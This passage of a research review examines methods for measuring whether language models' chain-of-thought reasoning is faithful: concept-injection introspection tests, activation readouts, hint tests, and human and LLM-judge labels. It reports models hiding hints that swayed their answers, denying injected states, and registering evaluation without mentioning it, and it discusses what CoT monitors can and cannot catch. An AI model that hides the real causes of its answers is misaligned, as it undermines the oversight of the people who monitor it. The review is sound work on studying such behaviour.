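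Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-positive rate is probably below 3%. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before it mentioned the injected word. In one failed trial, it denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and only then reported an injected thought, which it could have inferred from its own output.

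An injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Smaller models can fail this check. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked small open models questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese, and found that stronger injections increased their general bias towards "yes" but not their real sensitivity to the injection.

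In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among usable answers, Qwen detected the injection between 4% and 54% of the time, depending on the layer, and Llama between 4% and 32%. The models correctly named the concept less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Neither model gave a false positive, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

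The wrong guesses suggest that the models could detect something unusual but not identify it. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Correct guesses are also weak evidence of self-knowledge, because injecting a concept makes a model more likely to talk about it anyway. Lederman and Mahowald supported this account by putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand. At every layer, this helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection.

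They also asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes as often as it did about itself. At the other layers, it still gave false reports under injection. At one setting, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so it probably did detect some injections, but the usual yes-bias questions alone would not have revealed these false reports.

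*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. One group of features responds to unusual activations and suppresses another group that produces a default "No". The mechanism that names the concept is largely separate and sits in later layers. Before chat training, about 40% of the model's answers reported an injection, whether or not there was one.

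These findings make a model's denial of an injection hard to interpret. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction linked to refusals from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that training had taught the model to deny having internal states. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found signs of detection in the probabilities of models whose written answers denied any injection. Such a denial is an unfaithful self-report, even though the model contains the relevant information.

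### What exactly did the researcher plant?

An injection changes several things at once, so knowing that it took place isn't enough to show which of them a self-report tracks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They separated the two with a "gaslight" prompt, which tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept without intervening on its activations.

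Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives and a fair number of detections, but they often labelled the gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added an option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed this three-way test after largely reproducing the original result. The models may therefore detect anything unusual, whether it comes from the text or from their activations. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original test can't establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

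Singh and colleagues also re-examined an earlier type of study, in which researchers sorted a model's activations into categories and asked the model to predict the category for new texts. The correct answers came from inside the model, so success seemed to show self-knowledge. But simple classifiers did as well as the model or better, even though they had access only to the input words, before the model had processed them in context. A planted cause therefore doesn't test self-knowledge if the model can work out the answer from its input.

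A fair control for the injected pattern is also hard to find. Lindsey tried random patterns, which models detected less readily. Even at a high strength, only 9 out of 100 trials succeeded. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) objects that such controls match the size of the change but not how much it disrupts the model's computation. A meaningful pattern might be more disruptive than a random one of the same size, and the model might be detecting this disruption instead of the concept.

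Injection can also corrupt the information that a model would need to detect it. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) overwrote models' internal representation of their input without changing the prompt. The models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, didn't detect the change, and their CoTs confidently misreported the request. In Lindsey's experiment, a model could compare the added concept with its input, but here the representation of the input was itself corrupted, so the models had nothing to compare it with.

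These CoTs would be tricky to use for testing a faithfulness metric, because they are wrong about the prompt but may be right about the representation the model was using. If so, a metric that labelled them unfaithful for contradicting the prompt would be measuring accuracy about the input, not faithfulness to the process.

The "apple" guesses from the original type of experiment are more promising. When a model correctly detects an injected concept but names the wrong one, researchers know the description is false and could check whether a metric scores such reports lower than correct ones. They would need to control for injection making the correct word more likely, because that alone could change some metrics' scores.

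### Activations translated into text

Planting a cause doesn't help with ordinary outputs, whose causes nobody knows in advance. A tool that describes a model's activations might provide a reference for those outputs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a description, the other reconstructs the activation from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model had registered that it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this.

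A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a faithful description, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness. In principle, the two copies could learn to use a phrase to mean something other than its ordinary meaning, in which case the reconstruction would still be accurate but the description would mislead a human reader.

The Jacobian lens lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, but its raw readout can include spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy data and filters out these words, which makes it more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The need for filtering shows that a word in the raw readout isn't proof that the model used the concept.

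Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic is investing in tools that inspect activations because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. But the team doesn't yet consider tools that translate activations into text reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They would have to be even more reliable to serve as the reference standard for faithfulness metrics, since any error in the readout would count as an error in the metric.

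The errors could even put two metrics in the wrong order. Suppose a readout mislabels 20% of explanations. Metric A is wrong about 10%, none of which the readout gets wrong, so it agrees with the readout 70% of the time. Metric B is wrong about 30%, including all of the readout's mistakes, so it agrees 90% of the time. Metric B would look much better despite being wrong three times as often. Shared mistakes are a realistic risk when the readout and the metric both rely on copies of the same model.

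A readout also shows what a model represents, which may not be what caused its answer. A model might register that it is being evaluated without changing its behaviour, and an explanation that left this out could still be faithful. To test whether the evaluation affected the behaviour, researchers have to change whatever suggests an evaluation and see whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods, including changes to the prompt.

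For now, readouts are more useful for finding suspicious explanations than for labelling them. Researchers could measure how far to trust readouts by testing them on models with planted causes. For example, they could use MEMIT to edit a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, then check whether research appears in the readout when the model answers that she is not a singer.

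## Hint tests and the question of what counts as an admission

The easiest way to plant a cause is to write it into the prompt, as a hint test does. Many claims that CoTs are unfaithful rest on this test. Researchers must judge whether the hint made the model switch its answer and whether the CoT admits this, and either judgment can be wrong. They also disagree about whether a CoT that leaves out the hint is unfaithful.

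### The procedure and recent results

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models rarely mentioned these features even when the features changed their answers. Chen and colleagues applied the approach to models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

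Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. Use a classifier to decide whether the CoT acknowledges the hint.

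Young used 498 questions and six types of hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, or an answer supposedly taken from a leaked answer key. The five types that add text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the share of switches that the CoT acknowledged ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

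DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the classifier applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. Rates from different hint tests are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

Some more recent models still follow hints without acknowledging them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by planting a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. They took the share of questions on which a model followed the tag without acknowledging it, and subtracted the share on which it chose the same option with no tag. The difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. *Faithful or Just Plausible?*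 (2026) reports that, on medical questions, Claude acknowledged wrong hints in 51% of cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

### Did the hint cause the switch?

The third step counts every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint, but a model's answers also vary between runs of the same prompt.

Suppose a model chooses option B on 20% of runs for each of 1,000 hard questions, and a hint towards B raises this to 40%. If each question is run once without the hint and once with it, the model switches to B on 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 320 questions. It would have chosen B on half of those second runs even without the hint, so the hint caused only 160 of the switches. If the model mentions the hint exactly when it makes a difference, its CoTs never hide the hint's influence. Yet the test would put its rate of acknowledging hints that sway it at only 50%.

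Angdembay and colleagues found this problem in their own data. To build a test set for detectors, they gave two small models hints towards the right answer on problems the models had got wrong once, and collected the cases where a model switched its answer without acknowledging the hint. When they asked again without the hint, the models solved 59% of the problems in a single new run, and got only 25% to 29% wrong twice in a row. So the models could often have found the answer without help. This is especially likely with hints towards the right answer, because a capable model tends to find that answer by itself.

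Repeating the runs corrects this error. In the invented example, the model follows the hint without acknowledging it on 20% of hinted runs, and chooses B on 20% of unhinted runs. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as Dhoot and colleagues do, gives the correct figure of zero. Judging a single question takes more runs. If the model chooses B 20% of the time without the hint, there is an 11% chance that B never appears in ten unhinted runs, and a 1% chance that it never appears in twenty. When that many runs cost too much, switches to the other wrong options give a rough idea of the noise, because the hint doesn't point to them.

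Careful choice of questions also helps. *CRoS* (2026) adds hints towards wrong answers to questions the model gets right without them. The questions are open-ended, so a random guess will rarely match the hint. Dhoot and colleagues kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of four runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this roughly halved how often the model followed hints that required a calculation, which suggests that many of the apparent cases of hint-following were guesses on questions it couldn't answer. The filter is still loose, since a question a model gets right half the time has a 69% chance of passing.

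Young instead set the temperature (the randomness of a model's word choices) to 0 and ran each question once without a hint. If the answer changes when a hint is added, the added text should be the cause, though not necessarily because of what it says. Any extra sentence can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided between options. Researchers could test whether the hint's content matters by hinting at different options on the same question. If the model is following the hints, its answer should change to match each one.

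### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

The fourth step depends on what the classifier accepts as an admission. Young tested this in the study of classifiers mentioned earlier, by labelling the same 10,276 switches in three ways:

- **Keywords:** 38 patterns, such as "professor suggested", found acknowledgments in 74.4% of the CoTs.
- **Keywords, then judges:** a panel of three language models also checked the CoTs that matched no pattern, which raised the rate to 82.6%.
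- **Sonnet:** Claude Sonnet 4 read every CoT and judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The rate was 69.7%.

The choice of classifier also changed which models looked best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under keywords and judges, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The size of the disagreement depended on the type of hint:

| Source of the hinted answer | Switches | Keywords, then judges | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
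|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The grading system's key | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| A leaked answer key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

(The figures for keywords alone are inconsistent. Young's rates for the five hint types imply 81.9% overall, not 74.4%. The other two classifiers' figures add up correctly.)

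For the professor hints, Sonnet rejected 883 CoTs that the other classifier accepted, and the reverse happened only twice. Young describes a typical case, in which the CoT mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. A keyword match counts this as an acknowledgment because the hint is mentioned, but Sonnet rejects it because the CoT presents the answer as not depending on the hint.

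Young considers both readings defensible, and the study has no human labels to compare them with. Which reading is right depends on the previous step, establishing whether the hint caused the switch to B. If it did, the model's claim to have reached B independently is misleading, and Sonnet's verdict is closer to what faithfulness means, but if the switch was due to chance, the claim may be true. A strict classifier's verdicts are therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the hint changed the answer.

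Dhoot and colleagues combined the two standards by having their judge check whether the CoT references *or* relies on the supplied answer. Even so, in a separate experiment with the final version of OLMo-3-32B, 76% of the CoTs that the judge classed as hiding the hint named the planted metadata. Many CoTs from this model focused on a made-up success rate in the same block of text instead of the answer. A keyword classifier would probably have accepted most of them as admissions.

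In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, which requires the CoT to state a decision to tailor the answer. Their cues indicate users' preferences instead of answers. For example, a model discusses a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees after seeing signs that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. All 15 models stated such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, so a hint test that puts cues only in the user's message could make a model look much more open than it is in other settings.

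The evidence that the cue caused the answer is weaker here. Gema and colleagues kept only cases where the model took no firm position without a cue. But they used each scenario with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored the cues and always took a side would match them half the time. The actual rate was between 0.43 and 0.58, depending on the condition, so the cue may not have caused some of the matching answers. Counting the scenarios where the answer switches sides when the cue does would be more convincing. The results also depended on the judge, as a second judge found more admissions for every model and ranked some models differently.

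The result also depends on which text the classifier reads. Many models write a long reasoning trace, which developers may hide from users, and then a shorter visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model gave the hinted answer. Only the reasoning contained a keyword in 55.4% of cases, and only the answer did in 0.5%. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained one 93% of the time, and its visible answers never did. The true gap in admissions may be smaller, because the keywords include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning. Even so, someone who reads only the visible answers will miss many admissions.

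### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Even a perfect classifier wouldn't settle what a missing admission means. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete CoTs as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many parts that work in parallel, so a CoT that compresses it into a few sentences will leave things out, but what remains may still be accurate.

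They first ran a hint test on three small models with three types of hint: a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares that mark the suggested option. In nearly every setting, at least 80% of the CoTs that accompanied a switch did not acknowledge the hint. They then scored these CoTs with the yes/no version of filler tokens and another metric, FUR. FUR trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, and counts the CoT as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without a CoT.

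The filler tokens metric classed more than 20% of the CoTs as faithful in many settings, and about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. FUR classed more than half of that model's CoTs as faithful in every setting where it could be applied. But the results varied widely. With the professor hint on one dataset, gemma-3-4b produced 83 CoTs that hid the hint, and neither metric classed any of them as faithful.

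This disagreement doesn't show that the hint test is wrong. A model can invent a reason to justify the hinted answer and then rely on it. The CoT then influences the answer but still hides why the model wrote it. The other metrics also have weaknesses. Filler tokens scored close to chance in Zaman and Srivastava's earlier validation study when models wrote their own explanations. FUR gives a CoT a chance to pass at every step, and its settings allow the forgetting to change up to 5% of the model's answers to other questions. If these accidental changes were independent across steps, a CoT with ten steps could pass by accident 40% of the time.

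The hint test used a poor classifier to detect admissions. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it against 100 cases they had labelled by hand, its accuracy was 80%, its precision 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that 16 of the CoTs admitted the hint, and that the classifier found 5 of them and wrongly accepted 9 others. Always answering "no admission" would have been 84% accurate. To deal with missed admissions, they repeated the comparison using only CoTs that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

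#### More samples

Zaman and Srivastava's second argument is that a model may admit the hint if it gets more attempts. They generated 128 responses per question and kept the *n* responses that switched to the hinted answer. If *c* of these admit the hint, the probability of finding at least one admission in *k* of them, chosen at random, is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They average this over the questions. For gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, it reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16. The other two small models stayed below 0.5, and with metadata or black squares the extra samples made little difference.

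They interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because more attempts shouldn't help a model that is truly unfaithful. But the score rises with *k* whenever some CoTs admit the hint and others don't. If 10 of 100 CoTs admit it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84, even though 90% of the CoTs don't admit it.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if admissions were just occasional, the score should grow in a similar way for every type of hint. But different base rates could explain why it doesn't. If a model admits one type of hint 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one admission in sixteen independent attempts is about 81% for the first and 2% for the second, so one curve will rise steeply and the other will look flat. The experiment also gives the model more attempts, not more room in each CoT, so it can't show that the model left out the hint because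 the CoT was short.

#### Hints that act through the CoT

Their third argument is that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the CoT. To separate this route from the direct one, they combined prompts and CoTs from different runs. Say that the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 with the original prompt and the original CoT (the numbers are invented):

| Prompt | CoT | Probability of hinted option | Effect |
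|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 0.10 | |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 0.30 | Direct: 0.20 |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 0.35 | Through the CoT: 0.25 |

With the professor hint, the effect through the CoT was significantly above zero for all three small models on every dataset, even though none of the CoTs contained words from the hint. The direct effect was usually larger than the effect through the CoT for the metadata hint, and usually smaller for the black squares hint. With Qwen-3-32B, a larger model, the CoTs written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer *less* likely.

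This is good evidence that these CoTs aren't just added after the model has settled on an answer. But we should expect some effect, because a CoT that led to the hinted answer will usually argue for it. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a more detailed test, which restarts the model from different points in its CoT to find the sentences through which the hint affects the answer. This could show whether a hint produces one badly flawed step or slightly biases many steps.

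Some of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples seem misleading, not just incomplete. In one, the CoT reaches the hinted answer by reinterpreting an electrical path as a physical path that has to stay clear. Others contain false statements that the original CoT didn't. A reader of such a CoT would expect the model to give the same answer without the hint, and would be wrong. It seems reasonable to call an omission harmless if it leaves the reader with an accurate but less detailed picture, and unfaithful if the stated reasons appear sufficient but the model would have answered differently without the omitted reason.

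### Why omissions matter for oversight

Zaman and Srivastava accept that a hint test usefully measures whether a model reports a known influence. For people who monitor AI systems, this may matter more than whether the rest of the CoT is accurate. If an agent approves a payment because of an instruction hidden in an email, a CoT that describes the invoice correctly but doesn't mention the email leaves out what a monitor most needs to know.

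To test how much CoTs help a monitor, Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, score how far each response had been tailored to the user's preferences. With the CoT included, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73. Including the CoT raised AUROC by only 0.010 to 0.019 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. The monitor did worse in conditions where models more often followed the cue without mentioning it (*r* = −0.54). This fits the view that omissions make monitoring harder, although some models and cues may be harder to monitor for other reasons.

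Hint tests may exaggerate the danger, because a simple hint is unusually easy to use without acknowledging it. Dhoot and colleagues also gave models hints that required some work, such as finding the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. If the letters are numbered from A = 0, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which points to option C. For most models, unacknowledged use of these hints fell to about the level expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed them often, but almost always did the calculation openly.

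This result is encouraging, since many dangerous plans would also take some working out. But the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't solve them or because they were less inclined to use them, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. To count as an admission, the CoT also had to show the calculation for harder hints, but only had to refer to the supplied answer or rely on it for simple ones. Models often showed their work even when they could have solved the hint without doing so, and further training might remove this habit.

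### What a hint test can support

A hint test covers only one way a CoT can mislead. A model that admits every hint might still do part of its reasoning in parallel without writing down the results, or encode steps in its choice of words so that a human reader can't follow them.

General claims based on hint tests can therefore depend on the metric. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful CoTs tended to be longer than faithful ones. A metric for encoded reasoning could give the opposite result, because a model trained to be brief might learn to pack more hidden meaning into each word. The pattern may not hold even across hint tests. In *Lie to Me*, Young found no consistent relationship between the typical length of a model's CoTs and how often it acknowledged hints, though comparing models isn't the same as comparing CoTs from one model.

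Running every available metric wouldn't settle the matter either, because some of them rely on out-of-distribution inputs. A developer can instead make a narrower claim that names the cue, where it appeared, and what counted as an admission. For example, others can check the claim that the model admits using a leaked answer key in 80% of the cases where repeated runs show that the key changed its answer, but not the broader claim that its reasoning is 80% faithful.

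## Agreement with human judgment

A hint test only covers causes that researchers plant. On ordinary outputs, researchers can check whether a metric agrees with people's judgments of faithfulness. But as Jacovi and Goldberg object, people can't see the model's computation, so they may judge how convincing each explanation is instead.

Researchers once counted it as evidence for an attribution if it highlighted the same words that people mark as important. Suppose a model has learned that the token #1 means a positive review, as in Bastings and colleagues' experiments, and it reads "#1 A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". People would mark "amazingly well", so an attribution that highlighted those two words would match them perfectly, while one that correctly highlighted #1 would score zero. This overlap measures plausibility, which DeYoung and colleagues report separately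 from comprehensiveness and sufficiency in ERASER.

People also struggle to see how a model uses its own reasoning text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people which step in a text had influenced a later one, and checked their answers against counterfactual measurements. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where they largely agreed, the majority was right only 42% of the time. Judging whether a whole CoT is faithful is a different task and may be easier, but this result is a reason not to treat agreement between people as accuracy.

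### Expert labels for CoTs

FaithCoT-Bench (Shen et al., ICLR 2026) contains chains of thought that four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) generated for 378 questions on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning, so their labels rely on visible signs of two kinds of unfaithfulness. Post-hoc reasoning justifies an answer the model had already chosen, for example by ignoring the other options. Spurious reasoning chains contain gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps.

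Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled the CoTs in three rounds:

1. Each expert labelled every CoT independently and recorded their confidence and reasons.
2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or had low confidence, and refined the list of signs.
3. They checked each other's labels against the refined list, and discarded any case they still couldn't agree on.

The final kappa was very high, between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject, but it measures agreement after discussion. For example, if two experts each marked 30 of 100 CoTs as unfaithful before discussion, with 15 marked by both, kappa would be 0.29. If they then settled 20 of their 30 disagreements and discarded the other 10, kappa would rise to 1. A kappa from the first round would better measure how reliably people can make these judgments. Discarding the hardest cases also makes the benchmark easier for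 every detector.

One of the paper's examples has a debatable label. A model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and kept that meaning, then correctly concluded that it didn't originally stand for anything. The experts labelled this CoT unfaithful, saying it overturned its earlier reasoning without explanation. But a word borrowed from Greek isn't an abbreviation, so the conclusion seems to follow. The most common sign of unfaithfulness, skipping a step, is also debatable, because a CoT with a missing step may only be incomplete.

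Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods, including two baselines, against these labels. The table shows F1 for the methods they ran on all four models, averaged here over the 16 combinations of model and subject.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| LLM judge, whole CoT | 0.62 |
| LLM judge, step by step | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.45 |
| Early answering | 0.41 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.40 |
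| Removing steps | 0.36 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 0.34 |
| Random guessing | 0.32 |

Another method, answer tracing, tracks how the answer's probability changes over the course of the CoT. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so Shen and colleagues ran it only on the two open models. Its kappa was negative, meaning worse than chance, in seven of eight combinations, despite a seemingly reasonable average F1 of 0.47.

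### Why judges agree with the experts

An LLM judge has no more access to another model's computation than a person does. Shen and colleagues gave the judge of whole CoTs much the same instructions as the experts, with the same labels and the same two kinds of unfaithfulness. The judge's prompt describes specific signs, such as a sudden change of conclusion without an explanation. The judge may therefore have outscored the corruption tests because it applied the experts' checklist to the same text, while the corruption tests measured something else. To test this, researchers could run the judge on cases with a planted cause that leaves none of these signs in the text.

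Detectors that use a model's internal activations offer some indirect evidence about whether human labels track the model's computation. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that compares a map of the model's computation with its CoT. They trained it on the experts' labels, so its success can't independently confirm that the labels are right. On Llama's answers to the logic questions, its F1 was 0.61, while the judge of whole CoTs had scored 0.78 in the original benchmark. If the labels closely tracked the computation, we might expect access to that computation to help more, though the detector may just be poor.

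Angdembay and colleagues found a hint that the labels contain something the judge misses. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on Llama's activations at the end of each CoT. Among wrong answers, the probe separated faithful from unfaithful CoTs with an AUROC of about 0.67. Its scores barely correlated with a judge's (0.05), and combining the two raised the judge's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. A classifier using only text features did no better than chance. This evidence comes from 144 CoTs by one model, and a stronger text classifier might find the same signal in the text.

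#### Judges as substitutes for annotators

Human labels are expensive, so many studies check a judge against people on a small sample and then use it to label the rest. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) did this for the reasoning of robot-control models. Across five checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of four annotators on 87% to 95% of cases. Kappa was only 0.385 to 0.720, but on four of the checks this was similar to the agreement between annotators.

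When people barely agree with each other, it isn't very reassuring that a judge agrees with them equally well. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about images, the agreement score for faithfulness was 0.443 between people and 0.488 between the judge and a single person. The judge's agreement with the human consensus was higher, at 0.574, which suggests that the 0.443 mostly shows how noisy a single person's ratings are. It can't be a ceiling on how well a rater can do, although the paper treats it as one and concludes that the judge has reached it.

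Agreement rates from small samples can also be misleading. In a pilot for *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a judge agreed with a person on 91% of 23 cases from one dataset, all from an easy group. In the main study, two annotators labeled 500 cases without discussing them until both had finished. The judge agreed with the annotators on 74% of the cases it had decided.

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) tested judges on planted errors. They took 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step, and had a language model replace one middle step with a plausible but illogical one. In one task, the judge saw the solution up to a given step and decided whether that step followed. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to find the bad step, if there was one.

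| Judge | Bad step flagged | Good step flagged | Altered solution flagged | Intact solution flagged | Bad step located exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

Most importantly, when the judges were given whole solutions, they reported errors in 40% to 55% of those that had none. They were also poor at noticing missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still rated the solutions' completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average, while GPT-4.1 rated it at 2.2 when it was given the deleted steps. This reference score also comes from a language model, but the difference is worrying because skipped steps are the most common sign of unfaithfulness in FaithCoT-Bench.

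All three judges date from 2025, and newer models may do better. Mittal and Arike also use "faithfulness" to mean that the steps are valid and complete. Their test therefore measures how carefully a judge reads, and a careful judge could still miss a hidden cause.

### The correctness confound

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with correctness. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) confuses the two in its definition, which counts a CoT as unfaithful if the reasoning is wrong and the answer right, or the reverse. By this definition, wrong reasoning for a wrong answer is always faithful, even if the model made that reasoning up.

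Accuracy can also distort comparisons between models. Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a CoT, and treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often favour one letter whatever the question, so their answers can match for reasons unrelated to the CoT. To correct for this, they divided the rate by how often the model, without a CoT, chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score had a strong positive correlation with accuracy across models and benchmarks (R² = 0.74), whereas the original score had almost none (R² = 0.025).

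Bentham and colleagues conclude that the metric may be a poor measure of faithfulness, but their correction probably creates part of the correlation with accuracy. If a model answers every four-option question correctly, with or without a CoT, its answers always match. After shuffling, the right option keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so the corrected score is 1 / 0.25 = 4. A model that always chooses A gets 1 / 1 = 1. The accurate model therefore looks four times as unfaithful, although both models always gave the same answer with and without a CoT. Some of the correlation may still be real, because a model that can already solve a problem needs its CoT less.

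#### Right and wrong answers in FaithCoT-Bench

Angdembay and colleagues looked for the same confound in individual CoTs. They compared several metrics with the experts' labels, first on all answers and then on wrong and right answers separately. They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge, without giving it the right answers. The table shows AUROC for detecting unfaithful CoTs.

| Signal | All answers | Wrong answers | Right answers |
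|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Shifts in the answer between steps, reversed | 0.626 | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

(The judge's figures cover all 1,303 labelled CoTs. The others cover 633 CoTs from the two open models, on which the judge's scores were similar.)

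Across all answers, only the judge did better than knowing whether the answer was wrong. Among wrong answers, where a metric has to tell an honest mistake from an unfaithful one, no metric was detectably better than chance. But the margins of error are wide. The interval for the reversed step-removal metric runs from 0.46 to 0.60, so it may be modestly better than chance.

The judge's score fell from 0.830 on right answers to 0.679 on wrong ones. Even the lower figure overstates its performance because it pools four models; within each model, the score on wrong answers was between 0.60 and 0.66. The score also varied by subject. In algebra, it was 0.880 on wrong answers and 0.905 on right ones, but on common misconceptions it was only 0.604 and 0.724. This is consistent with Mittal and Arike's data, in which o4-mini caught bad steps more often when they contained more mathematical symbols.

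Part of the metrics' success on right answers is shallow. One metric, the number of steps that another language model judged not to follow from the earlier text, was mostly measuring length. Its AUROC across all four models was 0.622, compared with 0.620 for the total number of steps, and the share of unsupported steps was no better than chance.

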